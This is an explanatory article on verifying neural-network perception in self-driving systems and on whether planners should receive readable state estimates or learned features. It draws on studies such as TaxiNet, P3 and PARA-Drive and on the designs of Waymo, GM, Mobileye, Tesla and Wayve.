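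They applied the same method to a simulated model race car with a lidar. Its controller can complete any track if given the car's true position and heading. With the network's estimates instead, the worst-case probability of failure was 0.069 over four right turns and 0.338 over four left turns, so a clockwise circuit would be much safer for this car than an anticlockwise one. The probability was zero on straight sections, and the rule extends this result to straights of any length.

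That zero is uncertain because it depends on error rates measured from a sample. The researchers tested the network on 1,000 simulated lidar scans for each position and track section, and the calculation treats any estimate that never occurred in those scans as impossible. By the usual statistical rule, an event that doesn't occur in 1,000 independent trials could still have a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The proof is exact only if the measured error rates are taken as given. Watson and colleagues also advise taking the probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are so simplified.

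### An image generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues tried to include perception in the safety proof. They replaced the camera with a second network that generates runway images, then analysed the generator and the estimating network together.

The generator learned from 10,000 X-Plane images of 8 by 16 greyscale pixels, each with a known position and heading. It takes *p*, *θ* and two extra numbers that account for differences between images taken at the same distance and angle from the centreline, such as whether a painted dash is in view. When the generator's output feeds into TaxiNet, the combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixel values. Engineers can state sensible ranges for these four numbers more easily than they can define the set of all pixel patterns that look like a runway.

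For the proof, the software divides positions up to 11 metres from the centreline and headings up to 30 degrees into 16,384 cells, each 17 centimetres by about half a degree. For each cell, a verification tool calculates the lowest and highest steering angles that could result from any generated image. The equations of motion turn this range into a rectangle that contains every possible next position and heading. The software then marks every cell the rectangle touches as reachable.

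The rectangle is a little too large because it includes some combinations that can't occur. As a result, the analysis may fail to confirm that a safe cell is safe, but it can't pass an unsafe one. It also doesn't assume that errors are independent, because it allows for the worst image the generator can produce at every step.

The runway's edges are 10 metres from the centreline. The proof guarantees that an aircraft starting anywhere between them will stay on the runway if its initial heading error is reasonably small. The analysis is inconclusive for some cells in which the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards. This is expected, because an aircraft one metre from the edge, pointing outwards at 30 degrees and moving at 5 m/s, reaches the edge in 0.4 seconds. If the initial heading error is within 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds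 and stays there.

This guarantee is that the aircraft stays on the runway. Katz and colleagues do not claim that it stays within Boeing's limit of 1.5 metres. The guarantee also covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include a runway crossing or an unusual shadow. All the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to later work.

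The researchers measured how well the generator covered its own training images by finding, for each one, the closest image it could produce for the same position and heading. In the worst match, an edge line was at a slightly wrong angle. During the first verification runs, they noticed strange artefacts in images with extreme values of the two extra numbers, so they narrowed the range of those numbers from ±1 to ±0.8. They report that this barely affected the match with the training images, but the final proof therefore covers fewer images than the first attempt.

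This method splits the perception half again into two parts. The software proves how the network behaves on generated images, and sampling provides the evidence that those images resemble real ones.

### World models and a braking car

The extra numbers in Katz and colleagues' generator have no physical meaning, so a range of ±0.8 does not correspond to any particular range of conditions. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities. In its driving example, the extra input is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees above the horizon, so a proof over that range covers conditions that an engineer can name.

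Akinwande and colleagues call their image generator a stochastic world model. It learns to reproduce simulated camera images from the vehicle's state and the physical quantities recorded with each image. On the TaxiNet images, a version with 50,000 parameters had a typical pixel error of 3.7% of the brightness range, compared with 4.1% for Katz and colleagues' much larger generator. Akinwande and colleagues applied their verification method to a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle, but did not repeat the TaxiNet proof.

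A learned network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a 32 by 32 pixel image. It passes this distance, as a number in metres, to a second learned network, which also receives the car's true speed and sets the brakes 20 times a second. The car slows at 2.5 m/s² with no braking and at 7.9 m/s² with full braking.

The researchers considered starting distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 m/s (108 km/h), which they divided into 10,000 cells. For each cell, the software first tries thousands of random starting states and images to find a collision. If it finds none, it tries to prove that there can't be one. It calculates forwards from the cell, as in the TaxiNet proof, and when the results become too imprecise, it also works backwards from a collision to find the states that could lead to it.

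| Images | Generator | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, earlier method | Earlier generator | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale, new method | Earlier generator | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new method | World model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

In greyscale, the new method settled every cell, including the 39% that the earlier method left undecided. In colour, nearly all the undecided cells are ones the software hadn't yet reached. Akinwande and colleagues expect a complete analysis to take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

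The method found collisions in 35% of the cells, but most of these were unavoidable. A car travelling at 30 m/s needs 57 metres to stop, even with the brakes fully on from the start. The same calculation for all speeds shows that full braking would come too late in about 32% of the starting states. The method also counts a whole cell as unsafe if it finds a single collision there, so the networks added only a small number of failures to the unavoidable ones.

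The proof allows the sun's height to change at every step, which is unrealistic. But this includes the case where the sun stays at the worst height throughout, so the proof also covers persistent errors.

However, the colour images from the world model typically differed from the simulator's by 12% of the brightness range, compared with 19% for the older colour generator. Akinwande and colleagues state that there is no formal guarantee that their generator matches the camera it replaces. They also trained and tested it only on simulated images from one town, where the height of the sun was the only condition that varied. Rain on the lens could produce images that the proof does not cover.

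The more accurate of the two networks was harder to verify. In ten GPU-hours, the software verified 120 cells for a simple network whose distance estimates were off by 38 centimetres on average, but only ten cells for a larger network with an average error of 17 centimetres. An engineer may have to choose between a network that estimates distances better and one that is easier to verify.

### Proofs for networks that output steering

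A proof does not require readable outputs. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) verifies two networks that map a camera image directly to a steering value.

Parameshwaran and Wang's method, SEVIN, also uses a generator, but its inputs are eight learned numbers instead of distances or angles. They trained a pair of networks to compress each 80 by 64 pixel image into these numbers and reconstruct the image from them. The numbers form a *latent space*, in which similar images lie close together. They grouped the points in this space by steering value, so that one region corresponds to left turns and another to right turns. A verification tool then calculated the lowest and highest steering values that a steering network could output for any image generated from a region.

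Two of the five checks required the steering to be in the correct direction. The other three required it to stay within a range, such as 0.1 to 0.4. Both networks passed every check on ordinary images, and each check took less than a second. When the brightness could vary by 20%, one network failed the check for the 0.1 to 0.4 range. The other failed two checks when the variation reached 50%.

Checking steering direction under varied brightness took three to five seconds with 5,120 pixels and well under one second with eight numbers. But these checks establish much less than the TaxiNet proof. If a bend needs a steering value of 0.4 and the network outputs 0.1, the output is within the permitted range, but the car may still leave the road. Parameshwaran and Wang did not include the car's motion but plan to do so in future work.

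It is also unclear how independent the checks are of the networks they test. The paper groups images in one place by the steering value the network should output, and in another by the value it does output. If the researchers used the network's own output, the checks mainly show that it behaves consistently on images between those it has already seen.

Researchers can also run a closed-loop analysis on a network that outputs only steering. Katz and colleagues' method needs the aircraft's true position in the equations of motion, but the network doesn't have to output it. An image generator could feed such a network, and the rest of the calculation would be the same. Akinwande and colleagues cite 2025 work by Geng and others that used a world model in this way for end-to-end control, although the world model could produce only one image for each state.

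An engineer could set an error bound for a steering network. With the TaxiNet law as a reference, the aircraft stays within about 1.5 metres of the centreline if the network's steering is never more than 1.1 degrees from −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*. But a network that corrected more gently than the reference might be just as safe and still break the bound. Bounds on the errors in estimates of *p* and *θ* avoid this problem, because the estimates can be compared with true values. If the network outputs these estimates, the engineer can also change the controller without remeasuring all the network's errors, provided the new controller doesn't take the vehicle into situations where those errors haven't been measured.

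## What named quantities leave out, and designs that add learned features

TaxiNet's hand-written controller receives two numbers, so engineers can work out what it will do for every possible error in them. It also can't react to anything that those two numbers leave out. With *z* for the named quantities and *C* for the controller, a bottleneck interface computes

```
command = C(z)
```

When two scenes produce the same *z* but call for different driving, the car will get at least one of them wrong, even if every estimate is accurate. Many newer systems avoid this limit by also giving the planner learned features *h*, which are long lists of internal network values without names:

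```
command = C(z, h)
```

The planner can then use anything the network has extracted from the sensors. But it may also drive by *h* alone and ignore *z*.

### Hazards without a name

Suppose a police officer is directing traffic at a crash scene where the traffic light is green. A bottleneck interface might report a pedestrian standing 15 metres ahead and a green light. These values are the same whether the officer is waving the car on or holding up a palm. Engineers could add an output for the officer's signals, but they would need labelled images and a rule for each signal. They would then need more outputs for a road worker with a sign and a driver waving from a broken-down car.

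Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) gives an officer's hand signals as an example of a scene that needs a vision-language model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lanes may be clear, so a list of positions and sizes would suggest the car can drive past. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov says more generally that no list of variables is enough to make a good driver.

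Ordinary hazards can fall outside the list too, such as a child running into the road beyond the short range of CAL's hazard output.

### When a faint detection becomes yes or no

Conventional detection software gives each possible object a confidence score and discards those below a threshold. Sadat, Casas and colleagues warned in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020) that this can hide a solid object from the planner. With a threshold of 0.5, the software discards a dark shape on the road that scores 0.4, and the planner receives the same empty lane as if the shape had scored zero. If it scores 0.6, the planner treats it as certain.

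Moving the threshold doesn't solve this, because the right response depends on how much harm a missed object could cause. A 10% chance that a person is present is a good reason to slow down if they would be in the lane, but not if they would be on the far pavement. According to Sadat and colleagues, companies add a backup system to catch missed objects, but they train it separately, and it is hard to decide which system to trust when the two disagree.

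A distance also leaves out how uncertain the network is. "30 metres" could mean 29 to 31 or 20 to 40. An interface can include this range and stay readable. But if the network can't tell whether a van is in the car's lane or the next one, an average position would put the van on the lane marking, where it almost certainly isn't.

### Labels, and training across the boundary

Training a network to output named quantities requires labels, but a network that copies a driver can learn from the recording alone. In the post *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026), General Motors' director of onboard autonomy, counts learning from unlabelled drives as a major strength of end-to-end systems.

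Labels can reduce the amount of driving data a network needs, though. In *Autonomous decisions*, a Mobileye post, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) consider a rare agricultural vehicle that might appear somewhere in one image in 10,000 but directly ahead in only one in a million. Labelling every visible vehicle would then give the network 100 times as many examples as relying on images in which the driver had to react. They add that Mobileye's software creates these labels automatically, which reduces the cost, although engineers still have to build and check that software.

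Perception labels may matter less once a network has good visual features from another source. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) trained TransFuser with and without extra perception tasks, and the model's planning score was 83.6 with them and 82.6 without. When training also used targets from large pretrained vision models, the best scores were 89.3 with the perception tasks and 89.1 without. With the worst choice of target, the scores were 88.8 and 86.4, so the labels helped mainly when the targets were weaker. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GGDriver*, used no perception labels and reached a driving score of 72.2 on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop CARLA benchmark. These results measure only driving quality, so an engineer who wants the car to report the distance to a van still needs a way to train and test that output.

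Training each part separately has another drawback. Under *DeepDriving*'s speed law, distance errors matter most at short range, but Chen and colleagues trained the network on the accuracy of its indicators, which didn't take this into account. If the network were also trained on errors in the car's motion, it would learn to be most accurate where its mistakes affect that motion most.

Readable numbers don't prevent this kind of joint training, because the speed law is a smooth formula that a training signal can pass through. A threshold, however, blocks the signal. For example, raising a detection score from 0.40 to 0.41 leaves the answer at "no", so the planner's behaviour doesn't change and the training software gets no indication that the adjustment was in the right direction.

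Joint training can also change what a readable number means. If a car tends to brake late, training could correct this by making every estimated gap 10% too short. The car would drive better, but anyone reading the log would get the wrong distances. To prevent this, training has to keep penalising differences between the estimated gap and the true one.

### Occupancy maps

Sadat and colleagues at Uber's self-driving division and the University of Toronto designed a readable interface with no detection threshold. Their system, P3, predicts a set of overhead maps of the surroundings, each divided into cells 40 centimetres wide. For each cell, the network gives the probability that a vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian will be there at each of 11 moments from now to five seconds ahead. Separate layers distinguish parked from oncoming vehicles, for example, and mark places where a road user may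 be hidden.

The planner generates many possible trajectories and picks the one with the lowest cost. Part of the cost comes from comfort, traffic rules and progress. The safety part is

```
Σ over times and classes [ w × o(0) + u × o(m) × speed ]
```

where *o(0)* is the highest occupancy probability in any cell the car would touch, and *o(m)* is the highest within a safety margin around the car. The weights *w* and *u* are learned from human driving.

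Suppose *w* is 100, *u* is 2 per m/s, and a cell has a 30% chance of containing a vehicle. For one moment of the trajectory, the cost of crossing that cell at 10 m/s is 30 + 6 = 36. The cost of passing it within the margin is 6 at the same speed and 3 at 5 m/s. If the chance is only 3%, all these costs fall to a tenth. The planner can therefore slow down slightly for a vehicle that probably isn't there. With a threshold of 0.5, the cost would be zero in every case.

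The map is also a bottleneck interface for information about other road users, because the planner has no other source for it. The planner receives the road map, the route, the traffic lights and the car's own motion separately. Sadat and colleagues trained the whole system together but kept a separate penalty for errors in the maps. They also scaled the training signal passed from the planner to the perception layers, because training was otherwise unstable.

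The table compares the occupancy map with predicted trajectories for each detected road user. It shows how often the planned motion led to a collision within five seconds on recorded drives.

| What the planner receives | Parts trained separately | Parts trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted trajectories of detected road users | 2.94% | 2.21% |
| The same trajectories, drawn as an occupancy map | 2.36% | Not reported |
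| Occupancy map predicted directly | 1.96% | 1.78% |

More than half of the improvement from 2.94% to 1.96% comes from drawing the trajectories as a map, which adds no information about the scene. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from how the planner uses its input rather than from preserving faint detections. Training the parts together also helped, and both interfaces stayed readable.

Sadat and colleagues then ran closed-loop simulations of 80 difficult scenes, in which one or two initially hidden vehicles cut across the car's route. The car collided in 9.8% of runs when it used the occupancy map and in 18.5% when it used predicted trajectories. The test suited P3, which has layers for hidden road users.

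Another planner tested alongside P3 uses a cost map without named quantities, learned directly from the sensor features, and produces detections only as side outputs. Its open-loop collision rate was 5.22%, almost three times P3's. This counts against the idea that a readable bottleneck must make driving worse. But P3 also had hand-designed costs for traffic rules and checked the car's whole outline for collisions, while the other planner checked only its centre, so the interface may explain only part of the difference.

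Occupancy maps still can't identify hazards that have no category of their own. An officer would appear as a pedestrian, and a burning car as a vehicle. The maps also omit how the probabilities of different cells depend on each other. If an oncoming car is equally likely to turn or go straight, both places get a probability of 0.5, but the map doesn't show that the car can't be in both.

### Passing learned features to the planner

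Few experiments vary only the interface while keeping the data and network size the same. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) comes closest. It starts from UniAD, a 2023 end-to-end model whose modules track road users, forecast their motion, map the road and predict occupancy. A planner then uses features from these modules and from a learned top-down feature map of the surroundings, in which each square holds a list of unnamed numbers.

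One experiment removed the feature map from the planner's inputs and passed on either a module's readable output or its learned features. The planner also received a route command such as "turn left", but not the car's own speed. The table shows the average distance from the human driver's trajectory over three seconds and the predicted collision rate, both measured on recorded drives.

| Added to the route command | Position error | Collisions |
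|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.66 m | 5.88% |
| Boxes around road users | 1.10 m | 0.97% |
| Learned features from the motion module | 0.54 m | 0.14% |
| Map of lanes and road edges | 1.59 m | 1.22% |
| Learned features from the mapping module | 0.58 m | 0.20% |
| Occupancy map | 3.26 m | 1.85% |
| Learned features from the occupancy module | 0.78 m | 0.38% |

The learned features did better than the readable outputs every time, usually by a wide margin. This is weaker evidence than it seems that readable outputs discard something important, because the features from the mapping module must have carried information beyond the map. They led to few collisions, even though a map of the lanes contains no cars.

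That information may have included the car's own speed, which largely determines where it will be in three seconds. In the same study, a network that received only the car's own motion and past path had a position error of 0.56 metres and a collision rate of 0.20%, almost matching the best two sets of learned features. *DeepDriving*'s controller received the speed as an extra number. If Weng and colleagues had added the speed to the boxes, the gap between boxes and learned features might have been much smaller.

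This is a known weakness of open-loop tests on these recordings. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing the perception input barely changed the scores. The tests still have some value, because on turns and lane changes the network without cameras had a collision rate of 0.94%, compared with 0.14% for PARA-Drive.

### Outputs the planner can bypass

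In a second experiment, Weng and colleagues gave the planner only the learned feature map and the route command. They left out one of the readable tasks in each training run.

| Task left out of training | Position error | Collisions | Leaves the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 m | 0.20% | 0.32% |
| Mapping | 0.53 m | 0.16% | 0.71% |
| Occupancy | 0.82 m | 0.64% | 4.19% |
| Motion of road users | 0.86 m | 0.60% | 4.05% |

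Leaving out occupancy or motion prediction made the plans much worse, even though the planner never received those outputs, because learning to predict them had improved the shared feature map. Each task can partly substitute for the other. When Weng and colleagues left out occupancy prediction but passed the motion module's features to the planner, the collision rate was only 0.14%.

Switching off the same modules after training doesn't change the planned trajectory, so the finished PARA-Drive system can leave them off to save computing time. With them off, it runs 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. Engineers can turn them on for a display or a safety check. Weng and colleagues say that this design doesn't compromise interpretability, which is true if interpretability means having a readable description of the scene, but not if the description is supposed to explain what the car does.

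When the planner receives both readable outputs and learned features, each one's contribution is less clear. Suppose the log contains a correct box around a stopped van and a planned trajectory that runs through the van. The planner may have used the box but miscalculated the gap, or it may not have used the box at all. Training does little to make the planner use the box if the feature map already contains the same information. In Weng and colleagues' tests, adding the readable occupancy map to a planner that already had the learned features barely changed its position error or collision rate.

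An engineer can test whether the box contributes to the trajectory by deleting the box, keeping the features the same and generating the trajectory again. If the trajectory doesn't change, the box did not contribute to it. This test doesn't apply to PARA-Drive, because its planner doesn't receive the box. Researchers ran a similar test on vision-language-action models by editing their written reasons.

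Engineers can also train a planner to agree with the readable outputs. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) creates three training signals for the planner from the network's own map and its predictions of other road users' motion. This should make the planner less likely to plan a path through a van that the network has detected. But even after this training, the plan may still conflict with the readable outputs in an unfamiliar scene.

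With a runtime check, a readable output such as a box around a van can block a trajectory, and the log can show which output was responsible. When a trajectory passes the check, the outputs show only that it broke none of the check's rules.

### Later tests in closed loop

Weng and colleagues acknowledged testing only in open loop. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) started from PARA-Drive and tested in closed loop on Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes. They kept object detection as a training task but dropped the other tasks with readable outputs, because these did not demonstrably improve driving in initial tests and made the system much slower. This weakens the earlier evidence that all the tasks are necessary but doesn't refute it, because the two groups used different data and Holtz and colleagues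 still trained with labelled objects.

They also varied how much of the learned feature map reached the planner by removing squares far to the left and right and merging neighbouring squares. They kept the training data and most of the network the same.

| Squares passed to the planner | Driving score | Successful routes | Open-loop error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 66.9 | 36.4% | 1.45 m |
| 6,000 | 72.4 | 42.0% | 1.53 m |
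| 1,500 | 75.0 | 48.2% | 1.43 m |
| 375 | 82.6 | 57.4% | 1.43 m |
| 240 | 66.4 | 40.9% | 1.73 m |

Reducing the number of squares from 10,000 to 375 made the car drive much better, although the open-loop error hardly changed. With all 10,000 squares, the planner often focused on distant or hidden places irrelevant to driving. Holtz and colleagues think it had memorised landmarks from the training routes. Below 375 squares, the planner apparently lost information it needed.

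So a narrow interface can improve driving by removing distractions, which supports one of the arguments for bottleneck interfaces. But the 375 squares contain unnamed numbers that a person can't read, so the experiment doesn't show how well a short list of readable quantities would have done.

Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, tested readable outputs more directly. He left UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced its learned planner with 16 hand-written ones. These received UniAD's detected objects, predicted motion and maps of the drivable area, along with the route command and the car's own motion, but not the learned features. All the planners drove in HUGSIM, a simulator that creates realistic camera images from recordings of real streets.

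UniAD's planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Nine of the hand-written planners scored higher and seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8. Look chose it after seeing all the results, which biases the comparison in its favour, but the runner-up scored 41.0. In 80 scenarios with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit that car 31 times and the best hand-written planner hit it 13 times. The best hand-written planner did no better than UniAD's against cars that steered straight at the test car.

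In one scenario, a stationary car was 20 metres ahead. UniAD detected it, but its learned planner kept driving and hit it after four seconds. The hand-written planner used the detection and drove around the car. An investigator reading UniAD's logged outputs after the crash would have found the obstacle but no sign of why the learned planner had not avoided it.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and the best hand-written planner completed the route in 31 of them. Look concludes that the planner, rather than the perception, caused these 31 crashes. This is probably right for most of them, but the two planners drove at different speeds and along different paths, so they received different images after the first moments. Perception may therefore have been easier in some of the hand-written planner's runs.

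The comparison shows that UniAD's readable outputs contained enough information to drive better than UniAD did. It can't show that learned features are useless, because it changes the planner as well as the interface. The best learned model on the same scenarios, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9.

### Waymo and GM

Waymo and General Motors both describe systems that keep readable outputs and add learned features. In its December 2025 post, Waymo says its components exchange learned features and it trains them together. One component combines camera, lidar and radar data, and outputs objects and features. A slower vision-language model contributes information about unusual scenes, such as the burning vehicle. A third component uses the outputs of both to predict other road users' behaviour and generate trajectories. The model also produces objects, their attributes and a map of the road in readable form,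 which Waymo uses for safety checks, simulation and training.

A separate layer in the car then checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. In August 2026, Waymo called this layer "non-negotiable" and argued that a pure end-to-end system risks failures that nobody can explain. Waymo calls the layer independent but also describes it as AI-based, and wrote in the earlier post that the main model produces signals for the validation. If the layer relies on the main model's list of objects, it could also miss a pedestrian who isn't on that list.

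Understanding AI notes that engineers can test the perception component separately by checking whether it lists every object in a scene. This is an advantage over a system without such a list, but the check doesn't show that the trajectory component used the listed objects, because that component also receives learned features.

GM's design is similar. Agarwal writes that the trajectory generator receives decoded objects and maps as well as learned features. Guardrails then check the trajectories against physics, the drivable space and safety margins. Training can also use the readable outputs to penalise collisions and leaving the road, which should encourage the planner to produce trajectories consistent with those outputs. Agarwal says that readable outputs make it easier to determine what went wrong, but the planner can bypass them by using the learned features. The post reports no test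 of how much the trajectories depend on the decoded objects.

Both companies benefit from these arguments. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the standards Waymo recommends to the industry favour a company with years of testing behind it. GM plans to use one system as the basis for products ranging from basic driver assistance to driverless cars, so it has an interest in presenting that system as scalable and easy to validate.

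### Mobileye

Mobileye researchers Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz make the strongest case for a readable description of the scene, which they call the "sensing state". It lists road users, lanes, drivable paths and obstacles. They accept that it can't represent everything and that this limits the system. In return, each part of the system has less to learn and needs far less data than an end-to-end system, which has to learn from a huge amount of driving.

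Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz illustrate the problem with a system that fails once in a million hours, in a fleet of a million cars that each drive one hour a day. In their example, the failures come from 1,000 situations, each of which occurs once in a billion hours. To reduce the rate to one failure in ten million hours, the company has to make the system handle 900 of these situations. Since the fleet has one failure a day, they estimate that this would take about three years.

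Under their assumptions, it would take about 2,300 days, or more than six years. Each fix makes the next failure rarer, and once 200 situations are left, the fleet meets one only every five days. They acknowledge that nobody knows how rare situations are distributed, so the example illustrates the difficulty but can't be used to predict anyone's progress.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz cited Waymo as evidence that a sensing state is rich enough for a safe driverless car. But Waymo's later posts describe learned features passing between its components, so its current cars don't show that a list of named quantities is enough. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also suggested reducing the sensing state's limitations by adding a subsystem that bypasses it, which would let some information avoid the bottleneck.

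Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes the company's approach as one that combines end-to-end learning with purpose-built algorithms, keeps sensing, planning and control separate, and uses several types of sensor and fixed RSS rules. Mobileye sells driver-assistance and self-driving technology, and its 2024 post criticises Tesla, a competitor, at length. The post's figure of roughly ten hours between critical interventions comes from public data on Tesla software from that year and is weak evidence about current versions.

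### Tesla and Wayve

Tesla's network outputs control commands for the next steering and acceleration. In his October 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), who leads Tesla's AI team, said the company gave up a modular system that was easier to debug because "codifying human values is really difficult". For example, a car can brake early and gently for an obstacle or late and hard, and the best choice varies with the situation. To specify when a car should move into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, engineers would have to decide in advance how much unpleasantness justifies how much risk.

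These are good arguments against hand-written planners, but not against readable state estimates. Deciding when to brake is a choice of driving goal. A learned planner can make that choice from a readable distance and speed, as Mobileye's 2016 policy did. P3 learned its cost weights from human drivers. The puddle is a problem for state estimates, though, because the planner can't account for a puddle that the interface can't report.

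Elluswamy also argued that the interface between perception and planning loses information and makes uncertainty hard to pass on. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (June 2026), he conceded that engineers can attach probabilities to the readable quantities but doubted that this works well in practice. P3 is evidence that this approach can work, though only on a small scale compared with Tesla's fleet.

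Learning from people still requires value judgements. In a post quoted by Teslarati, Elluswamy argues that robots trained on human data learn human values. But people often roll through stop signs, and Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz report that, according to Elon Musk, Tesla had to remove such examples from its training data. Tesla therefore had to decide which human habits the car should copy, and it made that decision by selecting data instead of writing driving software. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz think this may make mistakes harder to find.

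Tesla has kept readable outputs. Besides control actions, its model can output vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries, a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, and answers in plain language. In 2025, Elluswamy called everything except the control actions auxiliary. In 2026, he compared the extra outputs to reasoning traces and said that engineers can use them to find out why an action was wrong. If a car parks too close to another, for example, they can check whether the reconstruction was inaccurate. As with any side output, an error there would suggest the cause but not prove it.

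Wayve, a British company, also trains a single model for the whole driving task and says that this helps the system adapt to new cities. But Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's architecture diagram and could find no details of how it works. In 2024, Wayve wrote about an "Emergency Reflex" subsystem that could use data from additional sensors. Understanding AI suspects that Tesla and Wayve understate how modular their systems are because investors like the idea of a radically different approach. Wayve raised $1 billion in 2024, and optimism about self-driving has supported Tesla's share price. Tesla also has an interest in selling its cars, which Elluswamy encouraged his audience to buy in 2026.

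### What fleet crash rates compare

Waymo and Tesla both cite their safety records in support of their designs. In December 2025, after well over 100 million driverless miles (160 million kilometres), Waymo reported that its cars had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. Elluswamy said that over 10 billion miles (16 billion kilometres), driving with Tesla's software was twice as safe as driving a Tesla by hand with its active safety features on.

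The two figures measure different things. Waymo's figure covers serious injuries in a driverless taxi service. Tesla's comes mostly from customers' cars, where a person can step in. Its comparison group also already has automatic safety features, and people may use Tesla's software on easier roads than the ones they drive by hand.

Even with the same measure, a comparison of Waymo and Tesla would reflect their whole services, not only their interfaces. Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, Tesla relies mainly on cameras, and they operate in different places. To measure the interface's effect, a company would have to run two versions of its software in the same cars on the same roads, one with a readable bottleneck and one whose planner also receives learned features.
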